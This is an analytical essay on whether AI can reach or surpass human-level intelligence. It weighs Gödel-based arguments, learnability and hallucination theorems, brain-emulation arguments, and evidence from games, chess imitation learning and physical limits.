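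Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments against language models by the kind of limit they claim. Some sceptics believe that no computer could do what people do, however long it ran. Others believe that a computer could do it in principle but would take far too long. A third group believes that a suitable program exists but that no machine could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of arguments are of this third kind, including LeCun's argument about world models. A large enough network could contain a world model, so the argument depends on whether the network can learn one from text.

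A proof of the first kind would be the most powerful, because faster computers and more data couldn't overcome it. The best-known attempt comes from logic.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, which is about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a machine to check each step. It is consistent if one can never derive both a statement and its negation. According to the modern form of the theorem, every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic has some statement of arithmetic that one can neither prove nor disprove within it.

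Gödel found a way to write statements about proofs as statements about numbers. This let him construct, for any system F, a statement G(F) that amounts to "there is no proof of this statement in F". Suppose F contained a proof of G(F). F is strong enough that one could then also prove in it that this proof exists, which contradicts G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G(F), which means that G(F) is true.

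John Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 1961 that this makes minds essentially different from machines. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes his summary of the theorem, in which the unprovable formulae are ones "which we can see to be true". His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Suppose that some machine can do all the mathematics that a human mathematician can do.
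2. The statements it can prove are the theorems of a formal system, F.
3. F is consistent and includes arithmetic, so the machine can't prove G(F).
4. The mathematician can see that G(F) is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore do something that the machine can't, which contradicts step 1.

Engineers could add G(F) to the machine's axioms, but the enlarged system would have its own Gödel statement, and the mathematician would supposedly see that this one was true as well. The argument is meant to apply to every possible computer program.

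In a series of books beginning in 1989, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows the mind is not a computer. The argument still has supporters. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) lists it among the serious challenges to the theory that the mind is a computer. It also has many critics. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) attributes the argument to misinterpretations of Gödel's theorem.

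### Whether people can see what the machine can't

Step 4 is the most doubtful. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, and a machine working within F can normally prove this conditional too. The mathematician can establish more than the machine only by knowing that F is consistent.

People do seem to know that some simple systems are consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that ordinary arithmetic is, so they accept its Gödel statement. But a machine that works with the stronger axioms of set theory can prove the same statement. Lucas's argument has to apply to a system that matches everything a mathematician can do. Such a system might be as hard to survey as the billions of connection strengths in an LLM, in which case nobody could see that it was consistent by looking at it. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf criticised the argument in 1967 and suggested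 that we may be machines that can't find out which machine we are.

Step 3 may be false as well. Turing considered a similar objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, eleven years before Lucas's paper. He accepted that any particular machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, but he pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He thought that people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one, and that catching out one machine is not a triumph over all machines, since another might be cleverer. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) also credits Turing with the idea that the obvious way around Gödel's theorem is to stop expecting an intelligent machine to be consistent.

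Mathematicians aren't consistent. They publish false results and correct them later, and a machine could do the same. An LLM runs on exact arithmetic, but some of its sentences contradict others, so they can't all be theorems of one consistent system. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so a defender of Lucas could object that an inconsistent mathematician ought to believe everything. But a mathematician would do so only if they drew every possible consequence of their beliefs and never corrected a mistake.

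*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) separates two parts of a mathematician's work, choosing the assumptions that suit a question and deriving results from them. Gödel's theorem limits derivation. Choosing assumptions is informal and fallible, and nothing in the theorem prevents a machine from doing it.

Sentences that defeat a particular person are also easy to construct. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with an example like "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can consistently say so. No one would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than everyone else, so it is unclear why a sentence constructed to defeat one machine should show that the machine is less intelligent than people.

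Penrose tried to meet some of these objections. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) quotes the main conclusion of his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, which is that mathematicians do not find out what is true by "knowably sound" means. A sound method yields only truths. Penrose's conclusion does not rule out that mathematicians might use a method that is sound although they can't know it is, or one that is slightly unsound.

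The same book contains a second argument intended to close these loopholes. Suppose that F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning, and let F′ be F plus the assumption that she is F. She trusts her own reasoning, so if she assumes she is F, she takes F′ to be sound. She infers that G(F′) is true but has no proof in F′. But she reached G(F′) using only F and the assumption that she is F, so F′ does contain a proof of it. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that she is F.

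The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 1995 that her complete trust in her own reasoning could also be to blame. Suppose she is certain that everything she can establish is true, and consider the sentence "She cannot establish this sentence". If she could establish it, it would be true, so she couldn't. She concludes that she can't establish it, and in doing so she establishes it. Anyone who claims to know that all their reasoning is sound will run into this contradiction, whether or not they are a machine. According to *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems*, the philosopher Peter Koellner has found further problems that are probably impossible to resolve, even if one grants Penrose that the reasoning is sound.

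Gödel was convinced that human thought is superior to machines. But *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) explains that he concluded from his theorem only that either the mind infinitely surpasses every machine or there are truths of arithmetic that humans can never prove. Lucas and Penrose went further and claimed that the mind does surpass every machine. To show this, they would have to rule out the possibility that some truths are beyond human proof, and nobody has done so.

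If their argument were sound, it would apply to every present or future computer program, and so would come close to establishing that AI will never reach human level. It would also pass the check about people, since it attributes to them an ability that computers lack. But hardly any adults have ever tried to prove a Gödel statement, let alone one for a system as complex as a mind, so a machine without this ability could still match an ordinary person at everything that person does.

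### Non-computable physics

If people can do something that no computer can, their brains must contain a process that no computer can simulate. Penrose accepts this consequence, and *The Code of Mathematics* reports his conjecture that the brain needs quantum mechanisms to go beyond what is computable.

Penrose's argument requires a physical process that no computer can simulate, and quantum mechanics as physicists now understand it doesn't provide one. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, although it may take an impractically long time, so quantum computers can't solve uncomputable problems. Penrose therefore relies on a theory that doesn't exist yet, which would combine quantum mechanics with gravity and include a non-computable process. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he proposed that this process takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells.

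The new physics could rescue the argument only if it were non-computable, its effects lasted long enough in a warm brain to influence neurons, and that influence helped people recognise mathematical truths. No experiment has established any of these conditions. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the necessary quantum states in microtubules would last about a ten-trillionth of a second, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second or longer to fire. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions and calculated much longer times. Finding quantum effects in the brain would not prove Penrose right, because quantum effects can be computable. The proposal remains a conjecture that few physicists or neuroscientists accept.

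Even if Penrose is right, people might be able to build machines that use the same physics as the brain. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows that thinking may be a computational process in some wider sense, though not one equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. His physics would therefore support a very broad wrong-method claim, covering every digital computer, but not the claim that no machine could match us.

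### A theorem about learning from people

A more recent proof, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, attributes nothing special to brains. They assume for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation. They also allow that all of this computation may be fast, and that a program as capable as a person is possible in principle. But they deny that anyone could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

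They define a problem called AI-by-Learning and give it to a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like people. She can draw samples from a distribution, *D*. Each sample pairs a situation, *s*, with something a person might do in it, *b*. Situations are strings of *n* binary digits, so *n* measures how complex they can be. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the humanlike ones for situation *s*. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, short enough to fit in her computer's memory, for which

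P(*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The fraction is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour would be humanlike. For example, if there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are humanlike, the fraction is 1%, and her program only has to beat 1% by the small margin ε(*n*). This margin may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it stays above 1/*nᵈ* for some fixed *d*. Her method also needs only a similarly small probability of success.

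Her working conditions are also ideal. Her data contain no errors or bias, she can use any present or future learning method, and she knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is too hard for her, it must be even harder for real engineers.

Their result, the Ingenia Theorem, is that AI-by-Learning is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. The rate of growth matters because when *n* is 100, *n*² is only 10,000 steps, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, which would take a computer that performs a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years. Like most results of this type, the theorem depends on assumptions such as P ≠ NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

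The proof works by contradiction and uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples that each pair a string of binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. They know that either a small, fast program can always predict the single digit from the string, or no small program can do noticeably better than a coin toss. They must work out which is true. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this problem is intractable.

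Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could treat the strings as situations and the single digits as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the best resulting program on new samples. She could conclude that a perfect predictor existed if the program beat chance, and that none existed if it didn't. She would then have a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which is impossible, so her method can't exist.

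Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of systems built for a single ability, such as language or perception, because each ability covers an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind one piece at a time, because fitting the pieces together would mean solving the whole problem. If the theorem showed all this, it would support the wrong-method claim for every kind of machine learning, but not the never claim, because van Rooij and colleagues accept that a humanlike program is possible in principle.

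### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that van Rooij and colleagues' proof doesn't establish its main claim because the meaning of *D* changes. They introduce *D* as a description of what people do, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw samples quickly.

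The proof needs the second meaning, because the Perfect-vs-Chance samples may look nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn well from human behaviour but fail completely on those samples. Having such a method would not enable Dr. Ingenia to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a learner can use this structure. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess.

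To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet. The proof uses no facts about people, so it applies equally to the photographs, and it would show that no one can train a program to recognise them. Researchers trained such a program in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning the trivial task of telling whether a picture is brighter or darker than a fixed level.

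Van Rooij and colleagues do prove that some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn quickly from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. The mistake is to infer that a particular case is hard because the general problem is. Guerzhoy compares the learning problem to satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions. It is intractable in general but easy when each condition involves only two of the values.

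Van Rooij has stressed that the proof restricts *D* to distributions that a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this excludes far too little, because it still allows data in which each "behaviour" is the output of a cryptographic function designed so that nobody can work backwards from it. He also considers whether human behaviour might contain equally hard patterns, since people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. Learning may be much easier if the data include their written steps. Nobody could learn the pattern if the data left out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, but this would be of little interest.

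*Computational Brain & Behavior*, which published the theorem, accepted Guerzhoy's critique in 2026, while van Rooij has continued to present the result as established. Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, though he doesn't claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of humanlike behaviour and an argument that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. It would also have to allow for built-in assumptions that help a learner with certain kinds of data, as the design of some neural networks does with images.

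The theorem is also hard to reconcile with existing machines because its standard is low. Van Rooij and colleagues write that today's systems fail to meet even this standard. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible 20-character replies using only letters and spaces. If a million of them would be humanlike replies to some remark, a random one would be humanlike about once in 4 × 10²² attempts. LLMs easily beat that rate, given that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of conversations. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that such systems will fail when situations become complex enough, but their theorem is about how the difficulty grows and doesn't identify any level of complexity at which a machine must fail.

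Children are also a problem for the proof, because they learn from samples of human behaviour without needing trillions of years. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that children are born with abilities that evolution has adapted to the task, so they don't have to learn an arbitrary distribution from nothing. This is reasonable, but engineers can give machines built-in assumptions too, and the reply amounts to accepting Guerzhoy's point that a learner with suitable built-in assumptions can succeed where a general method would fail.

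Guerzhoy's 2026 paper argues that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then our existence would be an almost impossibly lucky accident, unless P = NP. Van Rooij and colleagues have a better answer to this objection, because evolution wasn't imitating an existing species and so never had to solve AI-by-Learning. But engineers don't have to imitate people either, because human-level AI only has to do tasks as well as people do, not in the same way. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself, and a move better than any human would play could count as a failure by the theorem's standard.

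An older argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor has a similar weakness. Fodor thought that human-level thinking requires a solution to the frame problem, the problem of working out what a change does and doesn't affect. The problem is intractable in general, but people don't solve it perfectly in every case, so a machine could match them without doing so.

### Errors that no language model can avoid

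A third group of theorems concerns hallucinations, the confident false statements that LLMs sometimes produce. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that eliminating them is impossible. In the paper's formal model, a computable function called the ground truth gives the correct answers, and an LLM hallucinates whenever its answer differs from the correct one.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method that Gödel and Turing also used. The models are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as are the possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. A computer can work out each correct answer by running the models and choosing a different response, so the ground truth is computable. But model 1 is wrong about every question,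 model 2 is wrong from question 2 onwards, and every other model is also wrong about infinitely many questions.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that this result holds whatever a model's architecture, training data or prompts, and that a model can't escape it by reasoning step by step or checking its own work. The paper concludes that outside help, such as a program that looks up documents, is indispensable. Such help can reduce errors, but a model combined with a look-up program is still a computable system, so one could add the combination to the list and construct questions that it gets wrong.

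The result is correct but easy to misread. It shows that for any model, there is some ground truth about which the model makes mistakes. The ground truth in the proof is artificial and depends on the models' own answers, so it doesn't follow that the model makes mistakes about medicine or history. Xu and colleagues argue that hallucinations are also inevitable in the real world because their formal world is part of it. At most, this shows that a model used to answer every possible question will sometimes be wrong. It doesn't show how often the model will be wrong when people ask it ordinary questions.

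*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) counters that a model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still hardly ever be wrong in practice. Suppose that people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and all others wrong makes infinitely many errors, but people will see an error less than once in a million questions.

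The same construction works on people if their answers are computable. We can add a person to the list of models, and the proof will produce infinitely many questions that person gets wrong. Sceptics could reply that human answers are not computable, but they would then need Penrose's argument or something like it. So the theorem can't show that machines will remain below the human level, and it supports none of the three conclusions. Even the not-yet claim requires comparing machines with people. If a model errs 2% of the time on some task and people err 5% of the time, the model is better at that task, even if its error rate can never reach zero.

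The computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a different result in 2024, which concerns how often errors occur. It applies to calibrated models, meaning roughly that the probabilities they give to statements match how often such statements are true. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only if they appear in its training data. When a calibrated model generates statements freely about facts of this kind, it will produce false ones at a rate close to the share of those facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. Kalai and colleagues continued this work in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

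This limit is closer to real use than Xu's, but it applies to a model that keeps producing statements whether or not it knows the facts. Someone forced to state strangers' birthdays would also be wrong about 364 times in 365. People avoid most such errors by saying that they don't know, and engineers can train a model to do the same. Tests can discourage this by giving zero points for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, because a model that guesses a birthday will then score higher on average than one that admits it doesn't know.

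## Whether the human level is a natural limit

The failure of these proofs leaves open whether human-level AI is possible. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two arguments that it is. One of them, the emulation argument, starts from the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
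4. Therefore there will be such AI before long, unless something like a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart or kidney do. Emulating a machine means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to roughly reproduce its behavior. Step 3 is then close to true by definition, as long as we judge intelligence by what a system does. Chalmers adopts that standard here to set aside the question of whether an emulation would be conscious.

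Anyone who rejects step 1 must believe that something non-mechanical helps to produce our behaviour. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects the brain in a way that nobody could emulate. Step 2 is easier to doubt, because it requires both that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as we like and that we can find out what to simulate.

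Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The argument assumes that we can achieve whatever evolution achieved by mechanical means. Chalmers mentions that evolution might have needed enormous luck. This objection is serious because only intelligent beings can ask how likely intelligence was to evolve, so we would find ourselves here even if it had evolved on only one planet in a trillion.

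An account of a talk by Chalmers, published by the technology think tank IEET, criticized him for blurring the distinctions between natural selection, artificial selection and evolution inside a computer. The difference matters because natural selection acted on organisms in the whole physical world, whereas engineers have to build or simulate a test environment. But engineers, unlike evolution, can study intelligent beings that already exist.

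Neither argument helps much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. By "before long" Chalmers meant within centuries. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100. The arguments don't support present methods either, since an emulated brain is not an LLM and evolution did not produce human intelligence by training on text. LeCun could accept both arguments and still hold that present methods are the wrong ones. The arguments do count against the claim that AI will never reach human level, because the brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts, and anyone who thinks no machine could match it has to explain what about it we can't reproduce.

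### Whether anyone could model a brain

Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists, offer a physical explanation. They argue that nobody can obtain a brain's equations and exact starting state, not that a brain would be uncomputable if someone had them. By their estimate, a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Computers can only run mathematical models, so if nobody can make an adequate model of the brain, faster computers won't help. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best possible emulation to a weather forecast, which captures the real weather only in part.

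Their formal argument is about ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents.

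Machine learning also struggles with a changing world, because its theoretical guarantees depend on future cases coming from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the future will keep departing from the data and no training set can be an adequate sample.

Yet the gamble is non-ergodic and we can model it exactly in one line, so non-ergodicity alone doesn't put a process beyond mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, but then their argument has to depend on whatever else makes those systems hard to model. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't mean that a system will fail. People too learn from a past that differs from the future, and Landgrebe and Smith think we respond well to new situations without preparation, which is what they mean by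 intelligence. As materialists, they have to accept that at least one physical system can do this, and that evolution produced that system without a mathematical model.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, accuses them of confusing the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems with the claim that no mathematics ever could. They assert the second, which would be a principled limit, but their evidence is for the first. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but well-established laws of physics rule out perpetual motion, and no such law rules out AGI. They also cite leading physicists who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics could happen. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus.

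He also doubts that AGI needs such a complete model. Landgrebe and Smith think self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof, but human drivers don't have that. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models can work, citing LLMs' mostly correct grammar, but insist that nobody can model a brain's total behaviour. This reply is weak if the aim is to match people's abilities, since an aircraft designer doesn't need a complete model of a bird.

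Their own comparison with the weather suggests another answer. A forecast for a particular day next month is nearly worthless, because small errors grow. But a simulation can keep producing realistic storms and cold fronts long after it stops matching the actual weather. An emulated brain might likewise soon think different thoughts from the original and still think just as well. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, makes a related distinction between emulating a type of brain and emulating one particular brain. The unpredictability of complex systems may prevent us from copying a particular person's brain, but it doesn't rule out building one of the same type.

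Landgrebe and Smith describe the kind of test they expect machines to fail. It should use continually renewed data from non-ergodic processes, keep that data out of training, and be designed to resist optimisation. GPT-6 Astra had learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 a month before their paper appeared, but they could answer that a game with fixed rules is not a complex system. Forecasting would be a fairer test. Elections, wars and markets arise from complex systems and constantly raise new questions, whose answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. If machines matched the best human forecasters for several years, Landgrebe and Smith's position would be very hard to defend.

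### Know-how and guesswork

Hubert Dreyfus's best-known argument was about skill. As Simon summarises it, computers may be able to know *that* something is so, but they will never know *how* to do things. A cyclist can't explain how she stays upright by listing facts. A rule such as "steer towards the side you are falling to" leaves out how far to steer, how soon, and what to do on gravel. Adding more rules requires further rules about when each one applies. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they have bodies and needs, which make some features of a situation stand out before they start to reason.

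This was a powerful objection to the programs of his day, which followed rules that programmers had written. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn from practice without anyone stating the rules. Chalmers points out that, on Dreyfus's view, the brain could still be a mechanical system that doesn't work by symbolic rules, in which case we could build an artificial one. In the 1992 edition of his book, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that a neural network would generalise as we do only if it had needs, desires and a body like ours. A robot that nursed patients well without ever having been hungry or in pain would be strong evidence against that claim. If robots with capable hands and plenty of practice still couldn't nurse, that would be some evidence for it.

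In his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Erik Larson bases his doubts on abduction, which means inferring an explanation for something puzzling. Suppose a shopkeeper arrives in the morning to find the pavement wet and the road dry. She can deduce that it hasn't rained, since rain would have wet the road too. Induction from other mornings would lead her to expect a wet pavement to mean rain. Neither inference gives her the idea that her neighbour has been washing his windows. No rule produces such an idea, and Larson argues that systems limited to deduction and induction will therefore lack something essential to intelligence.

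If the argument is only that nobody knows how people come up with explanations, it is a God of the gaps argument. People presumably do it by some physical process, whether or not we can write that process down as a rule. Astra did something similar when it worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, but a small game has far fewer possible explanations than ordinary life. A language model might also suggest window-washing just because it has read about similar puzzles. To answer Larson properly, researchers could give a system and human specialists real puzzles that nobody has solved yet, such as an unexplained power failure or the first cases of an unfamiliar illness, and compare how often each finds the right cause.

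### How machines passed the human range

Chalmers considers two reasons why machines might reach the human level but not go beyond it, and finds neither very plausible. The first is that people may already be as intelligent as any system could be, or at least that there may be no easy route from minds like ours to better ones. The second is that our ability to create intelligence might run out exactly at our own level. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy in our food, and nothing suggests that these constraints produced the best possible mind. Brain emulation might stall at our level, because making a copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original, but other methods don't have this problem.

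Games provide a record of what happened when machines reached the level of the best people. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimate how long the crossing took, and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has similar estimates for other tasks:

| Task | Start | End | Time taken |
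|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner (1957) | Better than the best human (2006) | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner (by 1987) | Better than the best human (2017) | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet picture recognition | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

The chess figure runs to 2006, not to Deep Blue's victory in 1997, because winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. In 2006 a program called Rybka achieved a rating of 2902, when the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The weakest program in the estimate had a rating of about 800 in 1957, so machines gained about 43 points a year on their way through the human range. By 2020 the best program had reached 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. On these figures, progress did not slow down when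 machines passed the best human. In the usual rating formula, a player who is *D* points ahead can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of the available points. The 2020 program was 676 points above the highest human rating ever recorded, so it could expect to score about 98% against that player.

The early ratings are doubtful. AI Impacts found no transparent source for them, and ratings that programs earn by playing each other may not be comparable with human ratings. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers tested some programs only against experts, so it is hard to tell when those programs passed beginners or average players. But these problems mostly affect estimates of when machines entered the human range, and nobody seriously disputes that they went beyond it. In Go, five months after AlphaGo defeated the world's top player, a new version won 89 of 100 games against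 the version that had played that match.

The slow crossing also surprised some people who expected rapid progress. *where the falling einstein meets the rising mouse*, a LessWrong post, describes how convincing its author once found the argument that AI would pass through the human range quickly, and contrasts that argument with Grace's figures. The range between a beginner and a champion turned out to be wide, but machines won't necessarily take decades to cross it in every task. On ARC-AGI-3, models went from under 1% to outperforming the typical person within a year.

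This record shows that there is no general barrier at the human level, since such a barrier would have stopped machines in games too. It can't show that machines will surpass people at nursing. Where machines' scores level off near the human level, the cause may be errors in the human-written answer key rather than a limit on the machines.

### Learning from human data

A more specific argument for a limit is that LLMs learn by imitating text that people wrote, so it seems they could at best become as good as the best writers of that text. We don't reason this way about people, since some students surpass their teachers. But students don't learn only by imitation, so it is fair to ask how far imitation alone can take a machine.

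*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform the people it learns from. Several small language models were trained on about a billion games from the website Lichess to predict the text of each game, character by character. The training data included no board positions or rules. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300 and a third from players up to 1500. The models then played against a standard chess program. The first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above any player in their training data, while the third did not surpass the best players in its data.

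Pure imitation can't explain this result. A model that copied its teachers' moves in the same proportions would play like an average of them, so it couldn't exceed the best of them. The improvement appeared when Zhang and colleagues lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable move. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always picks that move.

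Suppose that in some position every teacher finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that imitated the teachers faithfully would also find the best move only 40% of the time, but one that always chose their most common move would find it every time. The second model in effect takes a vote among the teachers, which removes mistakes that differ from one player to the next. The benefit came mainly from a small number of positions, as expected if weaker players tend to lose through occasional serious blunders.

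A vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the third model, which learned from less varied games, failed to improve. Their experiment is early evidence that imitating people doesn't limit a model to the level of any one of them, though the model still depends on what they collectively know. They stress that the experiment is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

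Companies have since relied much more on training with checkable answers. A model attempts a problem many times, a program tests each answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Nobody needs to know the answer beforehand, as long as a program can check it. The model still starts from human text, but this training rewards it for being right rather than for resembling what a person would write. The version of AlphaGo that won 89 games out of 100 went further and learned entirely by playing against itself.

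AI's gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 was within the human range, but the results of 2026 went beyond what any mathematician had achieved. Business writer Gautam Mukunda's *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, in The Korea Times, cites OpenAI's announcement that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, three years after the company had described its models as good at grade-school mathematics. This was OpenAI's own claim, and a mathematician guided the Riemann proof that followed in November. But no training text contained a proof of either result, so if even one of these proofs is mostly the work of a model, AI is not limited to existing human knowledge in mathematics.

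Writing has no such checker, and Mukunda thinks AI will remain weaker at it. Human judgment has to serve as the check instead, so the ceiling would depend on how well people judge writing rather than how well they write. Most readers can tell a good novel from a bad one, though few could write a good one. A model trained on readers' judgments could therefore surpass most writers, and perhaps all of them, before readers could no longer tell which of two books was better.

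### Physical limits and slow experiments

Chalmers accepts that physical limits will stop speed and intelligence from growing indefinitely, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be even close to those limits.

Energy is one physical limit on computation. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. An ideal machine running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If a brain has 10¹⁵ connections, which is a high estimate, and each passes on 100 signals a second, the total is 10¹⁷ signals a second, tens of thousands of times fewer. The comparison is rough because a signal is not the same as an erased bit, but it leaves room for machines to compute far more than the brain on the same power. Today's chips are much less efficient than the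 ideal machine, and large models need far more power than a person does, which makes them expensive to run but doesn't stop them from being more capable than us.

The speed of light also limits how quickly the parts of a machine can communicate. The fastest human nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres a second, so a signal takes a little over a thousandth of a second to travel 15 centimetres, about the length of a brain. Light travels 375 kilometres in that time. The speed of light therefore doesn't confine machines to the human level of intelligence, although faster signals alone don't make a system more intelligent.

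Slow experiments are a more practical constraint. The Korea Times column points out that research on cancer depends on living systems that take years to respond. It also notes that the laboratory at Los Alamos, where some of the world's best physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for just 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up only part of a process. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the total time and a machine does it *s* times faster, then

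overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for thinking and eight for experiments and trials. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in less than a day, but the experiments and trials would still take eight years, so the whole process would be only 1.25 times faster.

Mukunda concludes that the power of intelligence is unlikely to keep growing, because people apply it first to problems with fast feedback, and it helps less with the problems that remain. He may underestimate how much time a better thinker could save by choosing more informative experiments or running many at once. But even if he is right, human researchers have to wait for the same drug trials, so the delay gives them no advantage over machines. It does limit how much faster than people a machine could produce new drugs, no matter how much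 better it was at thinking.
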